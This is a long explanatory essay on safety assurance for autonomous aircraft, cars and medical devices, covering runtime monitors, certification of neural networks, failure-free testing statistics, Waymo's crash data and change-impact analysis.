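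The aircraft made 21 test flights up to September 2023, including dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

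Such rapid changes were possible because other safeguards backed up the AI. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes the layers of protection in plans for similar tests. The aircraft confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle. If the experimental controller crosses a limit, automatic safety trips switch it off and restore the normal controls. A safety pilot can also take over. Testers planned to try the monitor with both a scripted controller and the neural network, and to run every scenario in simulation before flying it.

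The safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights. Officials declined to say how often the AI won, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), and the programme's manager said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. Twenty-one flights are reasonable evidence for that, but much weaker evidence of how the agents would perform without the protection or in a real fight. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A tests didn't include real-world sensors, a contested environment or an uncooperative adversary.

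Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a more gradual monitor on the X-62A in September 2024 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). It mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, instead of switching abruptly between them. During the flight, it repeatedly simulates that turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates *h*, the smallest margin by which the aircraft would stay inside its limits. The backup's share of the command is e^(−*βh*), where the engineers choose *β*. With *β* = 1, the backup has about 5% of the control at a margin of 3, 37% at 1 and all of it at zero.

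A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits, which included a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and the edge of a forbidden area. Over 14 test points, the aircraft never crossed any of these. It did exceed its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real actuators behaved in a more complicated way than the monitor's model of them. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth.

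The guarantee depends on a model that treats the aircraft as a single point in still air, as Singletary and colleagues acknowledge. A wider margin would have prevented the overshoots but restricted the pilot more. No AI flew the aircraft in these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor that kept a neural-network pilot within limits, but only in a simulation of the X-62A and after its developers had tuned its parameters.

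The Air Force has since moved on to more F-16s. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that AI agents began flying these jets from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2026, a month after flights to check the new equipment. Pilots still sit in the cockpit and monitor the agents.

### Where monitors break

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the controller it checks can fail when the controller does. Suppose a controller gets a vehicle into danger once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to respond in one case out of 10,000. If these failures are independent, an accident happens once in 10 million hours. But suppose 1% of the dangerous situations arise because the camera missed an obstacle, and the monitor relies on the same camera. The monitor will then miss the obstacle too, and the rate rises to about one accident in 100,000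 hours.

A separate radar would help, though heavy rain might degrade both sensors. Software has the same problem. Zheng and colleagues warn that perception errors carry over into the scene description that later components use, so a monitor that reads this description inherits them. Livermore and Leonard suggest that a monitor can help protect an aircraft against jamming and spoofing, but this works only if the attacker hasn't also deceived the monitor.

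False data can also make a protective system act when it shouldn't, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Every monitor that can take control adds a new way for the vehicle to go wrong, so the hazard analysis has to cover unwanted interventions as well as missed ones.

The Simplex design also needs a safe fallback, and some weapons have no harmless one. A train or a car can usually stop, though a car can't safely stop on a level crossing. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its simple controller must do more than brake. The level turn that Singletary and colleagues used is safe only if no other aircraft is in the way, and they list collision avoidance as future work. Two monitors can also conflict, for instance if avoiding a collision means entering a forbidden area.

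The safe set gets harder to define as the task grows. For the braking vehicle, it depends only on speed and distance. The simplified model of the X-62A has eight variables, and a table with 100 values of each would have 10¹⁶ entries, which is one reason to simulate the backup manoeuvre in flight instead. Livermore and Leonard add that the line between safe and unsafe is often blurry and hard to fix in advance, and that more complicated scenarios need a more capable recovery controller. At some point the recovery controller becomes so complex that verifying it is as hard as verifying the main controller would have been.

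Simple monitors can't check some properties. A monitor on a syringe pump can cap the hourly dose of morphine, but it can't determine whether the patient should have morphine at all. On an armed vehicle, a monitor could use only a position, a turret angle and a clock to block the gun from firing outside a marked area or after a set time. Those limits would prevent some serious accidents, but they wouldn't stop the vehicle from shooting a farmer inside the area during the permitted time.

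A monitor that could tell the farmer from a soldier would need a perception system about as complex as the one it was checking. Engineers could train a second network on different data and have the system hold fire whenever the two disagreed. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that both networks might well misread the same difficult images. The engineers would have to measure how often that happens before claiming any benefit from the second network.

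## Certifying components that learn from data

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Most camera systems that recognise people, road signs or runways rely on one, usually a neural network. Aviation's software rules are designed for programs that engineers specify and then write, but a neural network's behaviour depends largely on numerical weights that are set by training.

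Suppose an aircraft has a forward camera and a neural network that locates the four corners of the runway in each image. A conventional program then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners. The network's code is a short routine that multiplies and adds, and everything specific to runways is in perhaps ten million numbers, called weights. Developers can't trace a requirement such as "recognise the runway in low sun" to particular weights, as DO-178C demands, because almost all the weights contribute to every answer.

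Measuring how much of the code the tests ran doesn't help either. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

The training data also acts as part of the specification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. On some runways, for instance, aircraft must land beyond a line painted past the start of the tarmac. If half the people labelling the training images put the runway's corners at the line and half at the edge of the tarmac, the network will learn a mixture of the two. No reviewer could find this mistake in the specification by reading the requirements.

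### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw software development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger pieces. EASA adds a second V for learning, making a W. The aim is "learning assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. Aviation Today (2021) reported that when EASA proposed the idea, the agency saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a network trained on a sample will perform well enough on data it has never processed.

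For the runway detector, the applicant first defines the operating domain: daylight, at least 5 kilometres of visibility, paved runways with standard markings, and distances from 3 kilometres down to 300 metres. The applicant then derives numerical requirements from this domain. If the camera spreads 60 degrees over 4,000 pixels, one pixel covers 0.015 degrees, or about 0.8 metres at 3 kilometres. If the sideways position error must stay within 8 metres at that distance, the network can misplace the runway by no more than 10 pixels.

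The applicant then specifies the data and checks it for gaps and wrong labels. Ten kinds of light, six of weather, five runway surfaces and eight distances make 2,400 combinations, and the network might behave unpredictably in any that are missing from the training images. The test images must also be independent of the training images. A camera records many nearly identical frames during one approach, so if engineers divide the frames at random, most test images will closely match ones the network was trained on. Engineers can avoid this by keeping all the images from each airport in the same set.

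Training takes place on the ground. The applicant records the data, settings and software used to produce each version of the model, so that an auditor can trace a fault back through them. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants need to qualify the training tools only if they want to count them as evidence, and that EASA prefers to focus on the finished model.

Next, the applicant verifies that model on the test images. EASA wants a numerical limit on how much worse it could perform on new data, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. If *n* independent test images are a random sample of what the aircraft will encounter, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than *ε* is at most e^(−2*nε*²). With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, *ε* is about 1.5 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 2% supports a claim that the true rate is at most 3.5%.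 But if the images came from only 100 approaches, and the model tends to get images from the same approach all right or all wrong, *n* is closer to 100 and *ε* is about 15 points. Tighter formulas exist for low error rates, but they too are valid only if the sample resembles real service.

The applicant also checks that image noise or a dirty lens doesn't move the detected corners much. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the answer, can help explain the model. A heat map might show that the detector relies on approach lights, which some airports don't have.

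Engineers then convert the model to run on the aircraft. They may round each weight to one of 256 values to save memory, which can shift the corners slightly. Choosing a processor is harder. Flaherty, in *Getting to trust AI*, reports that neural-network products for aircraft need 2 to 5 trillion operations a second for each camera, which would require something like a graphics processor. Manufacturers replace these designs about every 18 months and keep many details secret. Two chips sold as the same product can differ in timing, because the maker may have disabled different parts of each. Flaherty passes on advice to use field-programmable gate arrays instead, chips whose circuits engineers configure themselves and can document.

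Finally, the applicant repeats the tests on the flight hardware and compares the results with those of the original model. Speed matters as well as accuracy, since an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 35 metres in half a second. The remaining tests start with the detector and progress to the whole aircraft. If the manufacturer changes the processor, it must determine which evidence still applies.

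### Why regulators want frozen models

The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights don't change after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt in service, and it is concentrating its first approvals on learned ones. Flaherty notes that a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, although people often call neural networks non-deterministic. It is hard to predict what such a network will do with an input that nobody has tried.

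If a detector kept learning in service, each landing would make it differ more from the version that was tested. Two aircraft with the same certificate would soon be running different software.

Freezing delays improvements, though. Rivera and Dietrich (2020), in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, say that certifying a change to aircraft software often takes years and millions of dollars, while some carmakers send out updates every couple of weeks. They argue that autonomous software won't repeat a mistake once someone has fixed it, but this is less certain for a retrained network than for a corrected line of code, because retraining adjusts many weights at once and can spoil answers that used to be right. Even a small update therefore needs broad retesting, although medical regulators can agree to some updates in advance.

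### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, setting general requirements for systems that assist or cooperate with people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded in September. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA issued draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and to operations with no person present.

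The engineering standard that applicants would follow is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its standard will be called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, after a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and are then frozen, and only up to assurance level C.

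The FAA started from individual applications instead of general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the basic problem as a lack of engineering principles for systems that learn instead of being designed. The FAA plans to use existing processes where they work, begin with low-risk functions and settle new questions case by case.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the joint standard's emphasis on how developers work. The agency wants more attention to measurable properties of the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs.

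### Cars and medical devices

ISO 21448, one of two relevant standards for carmakers, dates from 2022 and covers functions that cause harm even though nothing has broken, such as automatic braking triggered by a metal sign above the road. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour. They can address known dangerous situations by redesigning the function or restricting its use, and they search for unknown ones through simulation and road testing.

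ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance specific to AI, including how to set safety requirements for a model and manage its data. If a car fails to detect pedestrians at dusk, engineers using ISO 21448 would identify dusk as a triggering condition. With ISO/PAS 8800, they would also investigate whether the training set had too few dusk images.

Medical regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten guiding principles for machine learning in 2021. Under these principles, developers should keep training and test data independent, use data that represents the intended patients, and monitor the model after release. They should also evaluate the clinician and the model as a team, because a doctor may trust a wrong answer. The principles are not detailed requirements, so the evidence needed for a particular device still depends on its risk and intended use.

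### What regulators have accepted

The clearest aviation example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA has agreed on what evidence would show that it complies with the rules. The network is at assurance level D, the lowest with any objectives, and under the FAA's policy for first approvals it should be frozen, meaning that it does not learn in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the case shows that existing processes can certify machine learning, but the FAA's agreement on how to show compliance is not yet approval of the product.

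It is also an unusually easy case because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which engineers can presumably run to get the right answer for any input. A runway detector has no such reference, so people have to label its images.

EASA's AI programme manager said the agency might certify an AI-based traffic detector early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. The paper EASA presented in September 2026 doesn't mention an approval.

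Cars with learned perception are already on the road, but that is little evidence that their networks have been certified. American regulators don't approve cars before sale, and Flaherty writes that European vehicle rules don't explicitly address AI-specific risks.

Medicine has gone further. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, as a moderate-risk device whose model does not keep learning in use. In a trial of 900 patients, it identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. That error rate would be unacceptable for an aircraft's flight controls, but it can be acceptable for screening because many patients would otherwise not be examined at all, and a specialist examines those the program refers.

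### Outside the training conditions

These results apply only to inputs like those in the tests. In WILDS, a benchmark published in 2021, a network trained to detect tumours in images of tissue was right about 93% of the time on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 70% of the time on images from a new hospital.

People can also create unfamiliar inputs deliberately. Flaherty describes the first large-scale test of sign recognition in best-selling cars, published in 2025 by a team at the University of California, Irvine. Cheap printed stickers could hide real signs from some systems and make others detect signs that weren't there. The attacks worked every time against certain functions but much less often overall than laboratory studies had suggested. Many of the cars stored the locations of signs they had detected, which made signs harder to hide but easier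 to fake.

An out-of-domain detector is meant to flag inputs that are unlike the training data. It might use the network's uncertainty or compare the input with training examples. Neither approach is reliable. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2018 that models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of pictures they had trained on. In OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark, the best methods had roughly an 80% chance of ranking an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one when the two were similar in content, compared with 50% for guessing.

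Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of runway approaches outside the domain and wrongly flags 5% of those inside it. If 100 of 10,000 approaches are outside, it catches 95 but also raises 495 false alarms. More than four-fifths of its warnings would be false, and pilots might start to ignore them.

Leahy and colleagues also point out that a detector may flag an unusual input, but it isn't designed to detect errors in the system's model of the world. Flaherty gives an example from a trial of an autonomous Royal Navy vessel, which stopped dead in open water as a helicopter crossed ahead at 100 feet and 100 knots. The helicopter carried a transponder of the kind ships use, and the vessel's software apparently treated it as a very fast ship. The signal was genuine, but the software's model didn't account for aircraft transmitting ship signals.

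### Whether learned components belong at the highest levels

Supporters of extending the existing standards can point out that most of an aircraft containing a neural network is still conventional. The joint standard would leave DO-178C unchanged and add guidance for machine learning, much as DO-297 did for shared computers. Rivera and Dietrich describe a framework from ASTM, another standards body, that would judge an automated function, even an imperfect one, by whether it makes flying safer than the available people would. Excluding networks could also delay useful safety functions, such as detecting obstacles that pilots miss.

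For now, both EASA and the joint committee exclude assurance levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA won't lower a network's level just because it is part of a larger system. A runway detector that guided a landing by itself would probably need level A, because a wrong position near the ground could destroy the aircraft. Under the current approach, the detector could be used only for a less critical function.

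The case for exclusion is strong for perception. If the detector processed ten images a second and misread only one in a million, it would still make an error about every 28 hours. Software could discard a single error, but a network that misreads one image of an unusual runway may well misread the next fifty. Ordinary level A software doesn't have to demonstrate a failure rate by testing either, but decades of service support the methods used to develop it, and learning assurance has no comparable record yet.

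The case for excluding learned components from level A is weaker for small networks with a few numerical inputs and an exact reference, such as those in ACAS Xu, because engineers can sometimes prove how they behave over the whole input range. A rule that excluded both these networks and runway detectors would be simple to apply, but it would ignore the large difference in the amount of evidence available for each.

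## How much failure-free operation shows

If engineers can't prove that a component is safe, they can still run it for a long time and count its failures. A failure-free record is stronger evidence the longer it is, and showing that a component meets the failure rates aviation regulators require takes an extremely long one.

### The rule of three

If a machine fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Statisticians usually call a result implausible if its chance is below 5%. Setting e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. So by this "rule of three", *n* trials without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/*n*. If the parcel drone stops correctly above a dummy 300 times in a row, its builder can claim with that confidence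 that it fails less than about 1% of the time.

"Confidence" here means that a drone with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 300 trials. The claim assumes that the trials resemble real deliveries, that the drone doesn't change and that testers notice every failure. One failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

Concorde carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident before one crashed near Paris in 2000. The fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights in that time, so its record could not show that the fatal accident rate was lower than about one in 33,000 flights.

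An aircraft system may have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a limit regulators first worked out for Concorde. An applicant would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure to show by operation alone that a system meets this limit. That would take a single aircraft flying day and night about 340,000 years, or a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, 1,000 years.

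Cars have an easier target than airliners because human drivers crash far more often. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. A self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles an hour. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, by Potter, gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That raises the requirement to 294 million miles, because the fleet would have to match safer human drivers.

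Measuring the fatality rate of a fleet that does have fatal crashes takes many more miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, a contributor asked why anyone would use only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover that distance in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400-year figure, but the cars would have to run essentially the same software for all 14 years.

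### Why testing can't establish ultra-high reliability

In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined ways around this problem for "ultrareliable" systems, meaning those that fail less than once in 10 million hours. They concluded that testing the finished program takes too long. Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement relies on a trend that nobody can check at such low failure rates. Combining several programs doesn't avoid the problem, because testing can't show that they fail independently.

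Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an assessor who has no initial opinion about a program and then sees it run for *t* hours without failing. If having no opinion is modeled in the usual way, the chance that the program survives another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the assessor should give it even odds of lasting another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving a billion more is about one in a million. An assessor who is confident after such a test that the program will last a billion hours must have been almost as confident before it.

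Ultra-reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that careful development, proof and experience with similar products are all reasons for confidence, but they argued that nobody could say how much confidence these justify, certainly not to nine decimal places.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In later work, the same school tries to quantify more modest claims. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. Assessors rarely have beliefs that detailed, so they tend to choose a mathematically convenient prior, which may be more optimistic than they intended. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply a more cautious method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and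 the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

Suppose a manufacturer designs a car to cause 0.11 deaths per 100 million miles, a tenth of the 2025 human rate. After reading the proofs, test reports and audits, an assessor is 90% sure that the car meets this goal, and has no view on how bad it is if it doesn't. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 0.11 and the remaining 10% just above 1.10, because a car barely worse than people is the hardest kind of bad car to tell from a good one. The odds that the car is at least as safe as people start at 9 to 1. Each clean mile improves them, and after *n* miles without a death they are:

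9 × e^((1.10 − 0.11) × *n*/100,000,000) to 1.

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 75 million miles. The answer depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief:

| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 75 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 10% | 519 million |

An assessor who starts with 50% prior confidence needs more miles than the rule of three requires, so the method doesn't always lead to earlier approval. It also doesn't make the airliner target practical to demonstrate. With 90% prior confidence in a goal ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours, an applicant would still need about 830 million failure-free hours.

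The weak point is the 90%, because it comes from expert judgement, and experts who have spent years on a project may be too generous. The calculation does at least make that number explicit, so others can dispute it. It also assumes that each mile is independent evidence, although a thousand trips down one street partly repeat the same test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes that assumption by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails when the one before it did.

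### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven enough miles for these ideas to be applied to its record. In its newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

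Waymo's *Safety Impact* applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven in five urban areas up to June 2026. The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most and counts every crash regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
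|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and treat the human rate as exact, which it isn't. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo scales up the human injury figure to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

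In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, released an outside check that has not yet been peer-reviewed. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) handled the reporting problem differently, using the companies' crash descriptions to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with an interval of roughly 59% to 75% that allows only for chance variation. The comparison used about 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human ones, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes.

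Crash descriptions can omit signs of severity, since the operator writes them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to code the same federal reports from several companies. In 18% of crashes where a separate field recorded an airbag deployment, the description left it out and the model judged the crash too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by counting every recorded airbag deployment, but other omissions could have made some crashes look less serious than they were.

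Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupant to injure, which Jang says accounts for about 42% of the difference between human and driverless crashes in how often they cause injury. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag fired fell about as much as crashes that caused injury. That is a good answer, and it makes the airbag figures a more reliable measure of how the cars drive than the injury figures.

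Critics have also questioned the standard of comparison. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the average human driver far too low a bar, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims over about 25 million miles than recent human-driven models. Quartz (2026) reports a different objection, that the cars stick to urban roads mapped in advance. The record is therefore evidence for that operating domain, and extending it to snow or country lanes would need a separate argument.

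*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, published by Understanding AI, reviews Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that Waymo's cars brake too abruptly.

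The mileage is still too small to show much about deaths. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths, and the rule of three requires 272 million miles without any. Waymo's mileage would fall just short of that even with no deaths, and there has been at least one. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, as tucson.com reports in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Nothing suggests that the Waymo was to blame, but the comparison counts deaths regardless of blame, for both Waymo and human drivers. Even if that was the only death, the data can't exclude a rate as high as 1.75 per 100 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately.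 The fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, though a rare fault that usually kills would barely show in the injury figures.

### Reliability growth and the cost of changing the software

Waymo's total of 271 million miles combines driving by every software release. The company says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for statistical comparison.

Engineers track how a system improves as people fix it by plotting total failures against total operating time. This plot is called a reliability-growth curve, and it flattens if the fixes are working. Its slope at any point is the failure rate at that time. Suppose a drone has had 10 failures after 100 hours, 20 after 400 and 40 after 1,600. The total is the square root of the hours, so the slope after *t* hours is 1/(2√*t*), which at 1,600 hours is one failure in 80 hours. Engineers can also use the curve to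 predict when the drone will meet a target. If this trend continued, reaching one failure in 10,000 hours would take a total of 25 million hours of flying and fixing.

Returns diminish like this because engineers find the most frequent faults first. Edward Adams of IBM reported in 1984 that about a third of the faults in the company's large programs would each cause a failure only once in some 5,000 years of use. Removing one such fault hardly changes the failure rate, and a system can contain many of them. The curve is useful for managing a test programme and for deciding whether a drone that fails every 80 hours is ready for a trial over farmland. It is weak evidence for very low failure rates because it assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data, that the drone keeps doing the same job and that repairs don't add new faults.

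Strictly, the rule of three applies to the failure-free record of one unchanged system, so *n* goes back to zero with every change. Engineers who count earlier hours assume that the change didn't matter. That may be reasonable for a corrected spelling on a screen, but it is much less so for a retrained perception network.

The rarer a failure is, the more driving it takes to estimate its rate. A hypothetical robotaxi fleet that drives 3 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks would cover 18 million miles with each release. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 68 injury crashes over that distance. A release as good as Waymo's average would have about 12, so the company could tell within weeks if a new version had become as bad as human drivers. For deaths, even 18 million miles without one would support only an upper limit of about 17 per 100 million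 miles, some 15 times the national rate. The company would replace each release long before it could tell whether that version's death rate was below the national rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a partial remedy. It lets an assessor treat the old version's record as a reason for confidence in the new one, then add the new version's own miles. The assessor must still justify how much confidence carries over, which a record of failure-free driving doesn't establish.

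### Downer's argument about airliners

The safety record of airliners seems to contradict this. Regulators approve each new type after a few thousand hours of test flying, and most turn out to be about as reliable as their manufacturers claimed. John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, tries to explain this in his book *Rational Accidents*.

He begins by arguing that tests rest on judgements that more testing can't remove. To find out whether an engine can survive a flock of birds, engineers fire dead birds into one on a stand. Somebody has to decide how many birds to use, how heavy and how fast, and each choice depends on a judgement about which differences from real flight matter. Some of these judgements will be wrong even when everyone involved is competent and honest, and the error may stay hidden until an accident exposes it. One of his main examples is the Aloha Airlines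 Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its roof in 1988, after almost 90,000 flights. Engineers had expected any tear in the skin to stop at the frame and release the pressure safely. They had not foreseen that many tiny cracks around the rivets could join up.

Downer argues that if tests and calculations can't establish reliability at this level, manufacturers must get it from something else, namely experience. Airliners have kept the same basic form for decades, and manufacturers introduce new materials and systems slowly. Investigators study each accident, and what they learn still applies to the next model because it closely resembles the last. Billions of hours flown by earlier aircraft are therefore evidence about a new one. In Downer's view, similar paperwork can't justify claiming the same reliability for a technology without that history, particularly nuclear reactors.

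The FAA's own reasoning gives him some support, because the agency keeps the one-in-a-billion figure on the grounds that aircraft designed to it have done well in service. Battery failures on the Boeing 787 also give him some support. The aircraft used large lithium-ion batteries, a type new to airliners, and Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries gave off smoke within two weeks in January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours.

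The Boeing 777 is harder for Downer to explain. It was Boeing's first airliner with computerised flight controls and had much new software, yet it flew for 18 years before a passenger died in a crash. He could answer that Airbus had already shown how to build such controls, and that the rest of the aircraft was familiar. But the 777's software had no service history when the aircraft first carried passengers, so careful development must have contributed a good deal to its safety. Innovation has sometimes made flying safer. Airbus's accident statistics show that jets whose computers prevent the pilot from stalling have fewer fatal accidents than the generation before them. However, Airbus sells such jets, and airlines improved their training and warning systems over the same years.

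A stable design can also mislead. The 737 MAX belonged to a family that had been in service for half a century, which made it easier to treat a new function in its flight controls as a small change. Downer could reply that the new function departed from the stable design. But if he can reclassify every failure as an innovation afterwards, his theory becomes very hard to refute. To be useful to a certifier, the theory would have to identify beforehand which changes leave the old record valid. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's inertial unit on Ariane 5 wrongly thought its old record was still valid.

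His case is more persuasive on how people know an airliner is reliable than on what makes it reliable. Good development methods may well have produced software that fails less than once in a billion hours, but only long service on similar aircraft gives people reason to expect the same of the next program. Robotaxis with frequent software updates lack that history, though a large fleet partly makes up for it by exposing common faults quickly. A weapon built in small numbers and rarely used in real operations would have neither the service history nor the large fleet.

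## Adding functions to a certified system

Every change to a certified system puts some of the earlier evidence in doubt. The manufacturer has to repeat some tests, or it will eventually sell a system that nobody has tested, but it could rarely afford to improve anything if it repeated all of them after each change. Change-impact analysis identifies which earlier evidence a change invalidates.

### Tracing the effects of a change

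Suppose the maker of the parcel drone wants it to spend less time over each garden, so an engineer raises its descent speed from 1 to 2 metres per second by changing a single number in the software.

The analysts first record exactly what changed, including the compiled program and any new tools used to build it. They then trace what depends on the descent speed. The links between requirements, code and tests help, but the analysts also have to look for effects that no link records, such as timing, physical forces and what people nearby expect the drone to do. Next, they check whether each piece of old evidence relied on something that is no longer true. Finally, engineers redo the evidence that did, and rerun some of the other tests in case the analysts missed something.

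The drone takes 0.1 seconds to react to movement below it and then slows at 2 m/s². At the old speed it stops in 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres, within the half metre its specification allows. At the new speed it needs 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres.

| Old evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| Stopping tests above a dummy | Invalid, because the drone now fails the requirement |
| Proof that the software never orders a descent while the camera system reports a person | Still valid, because speed doesn't appear in it |
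| Rate at which the camera detects people | Uncertain, because faster descent may blur the images |
| Battery endurance tests | Probably still valid, because each delivery takes less time |
| Severity rating for hitting someone | Needs review, because the impact has four times the energy |

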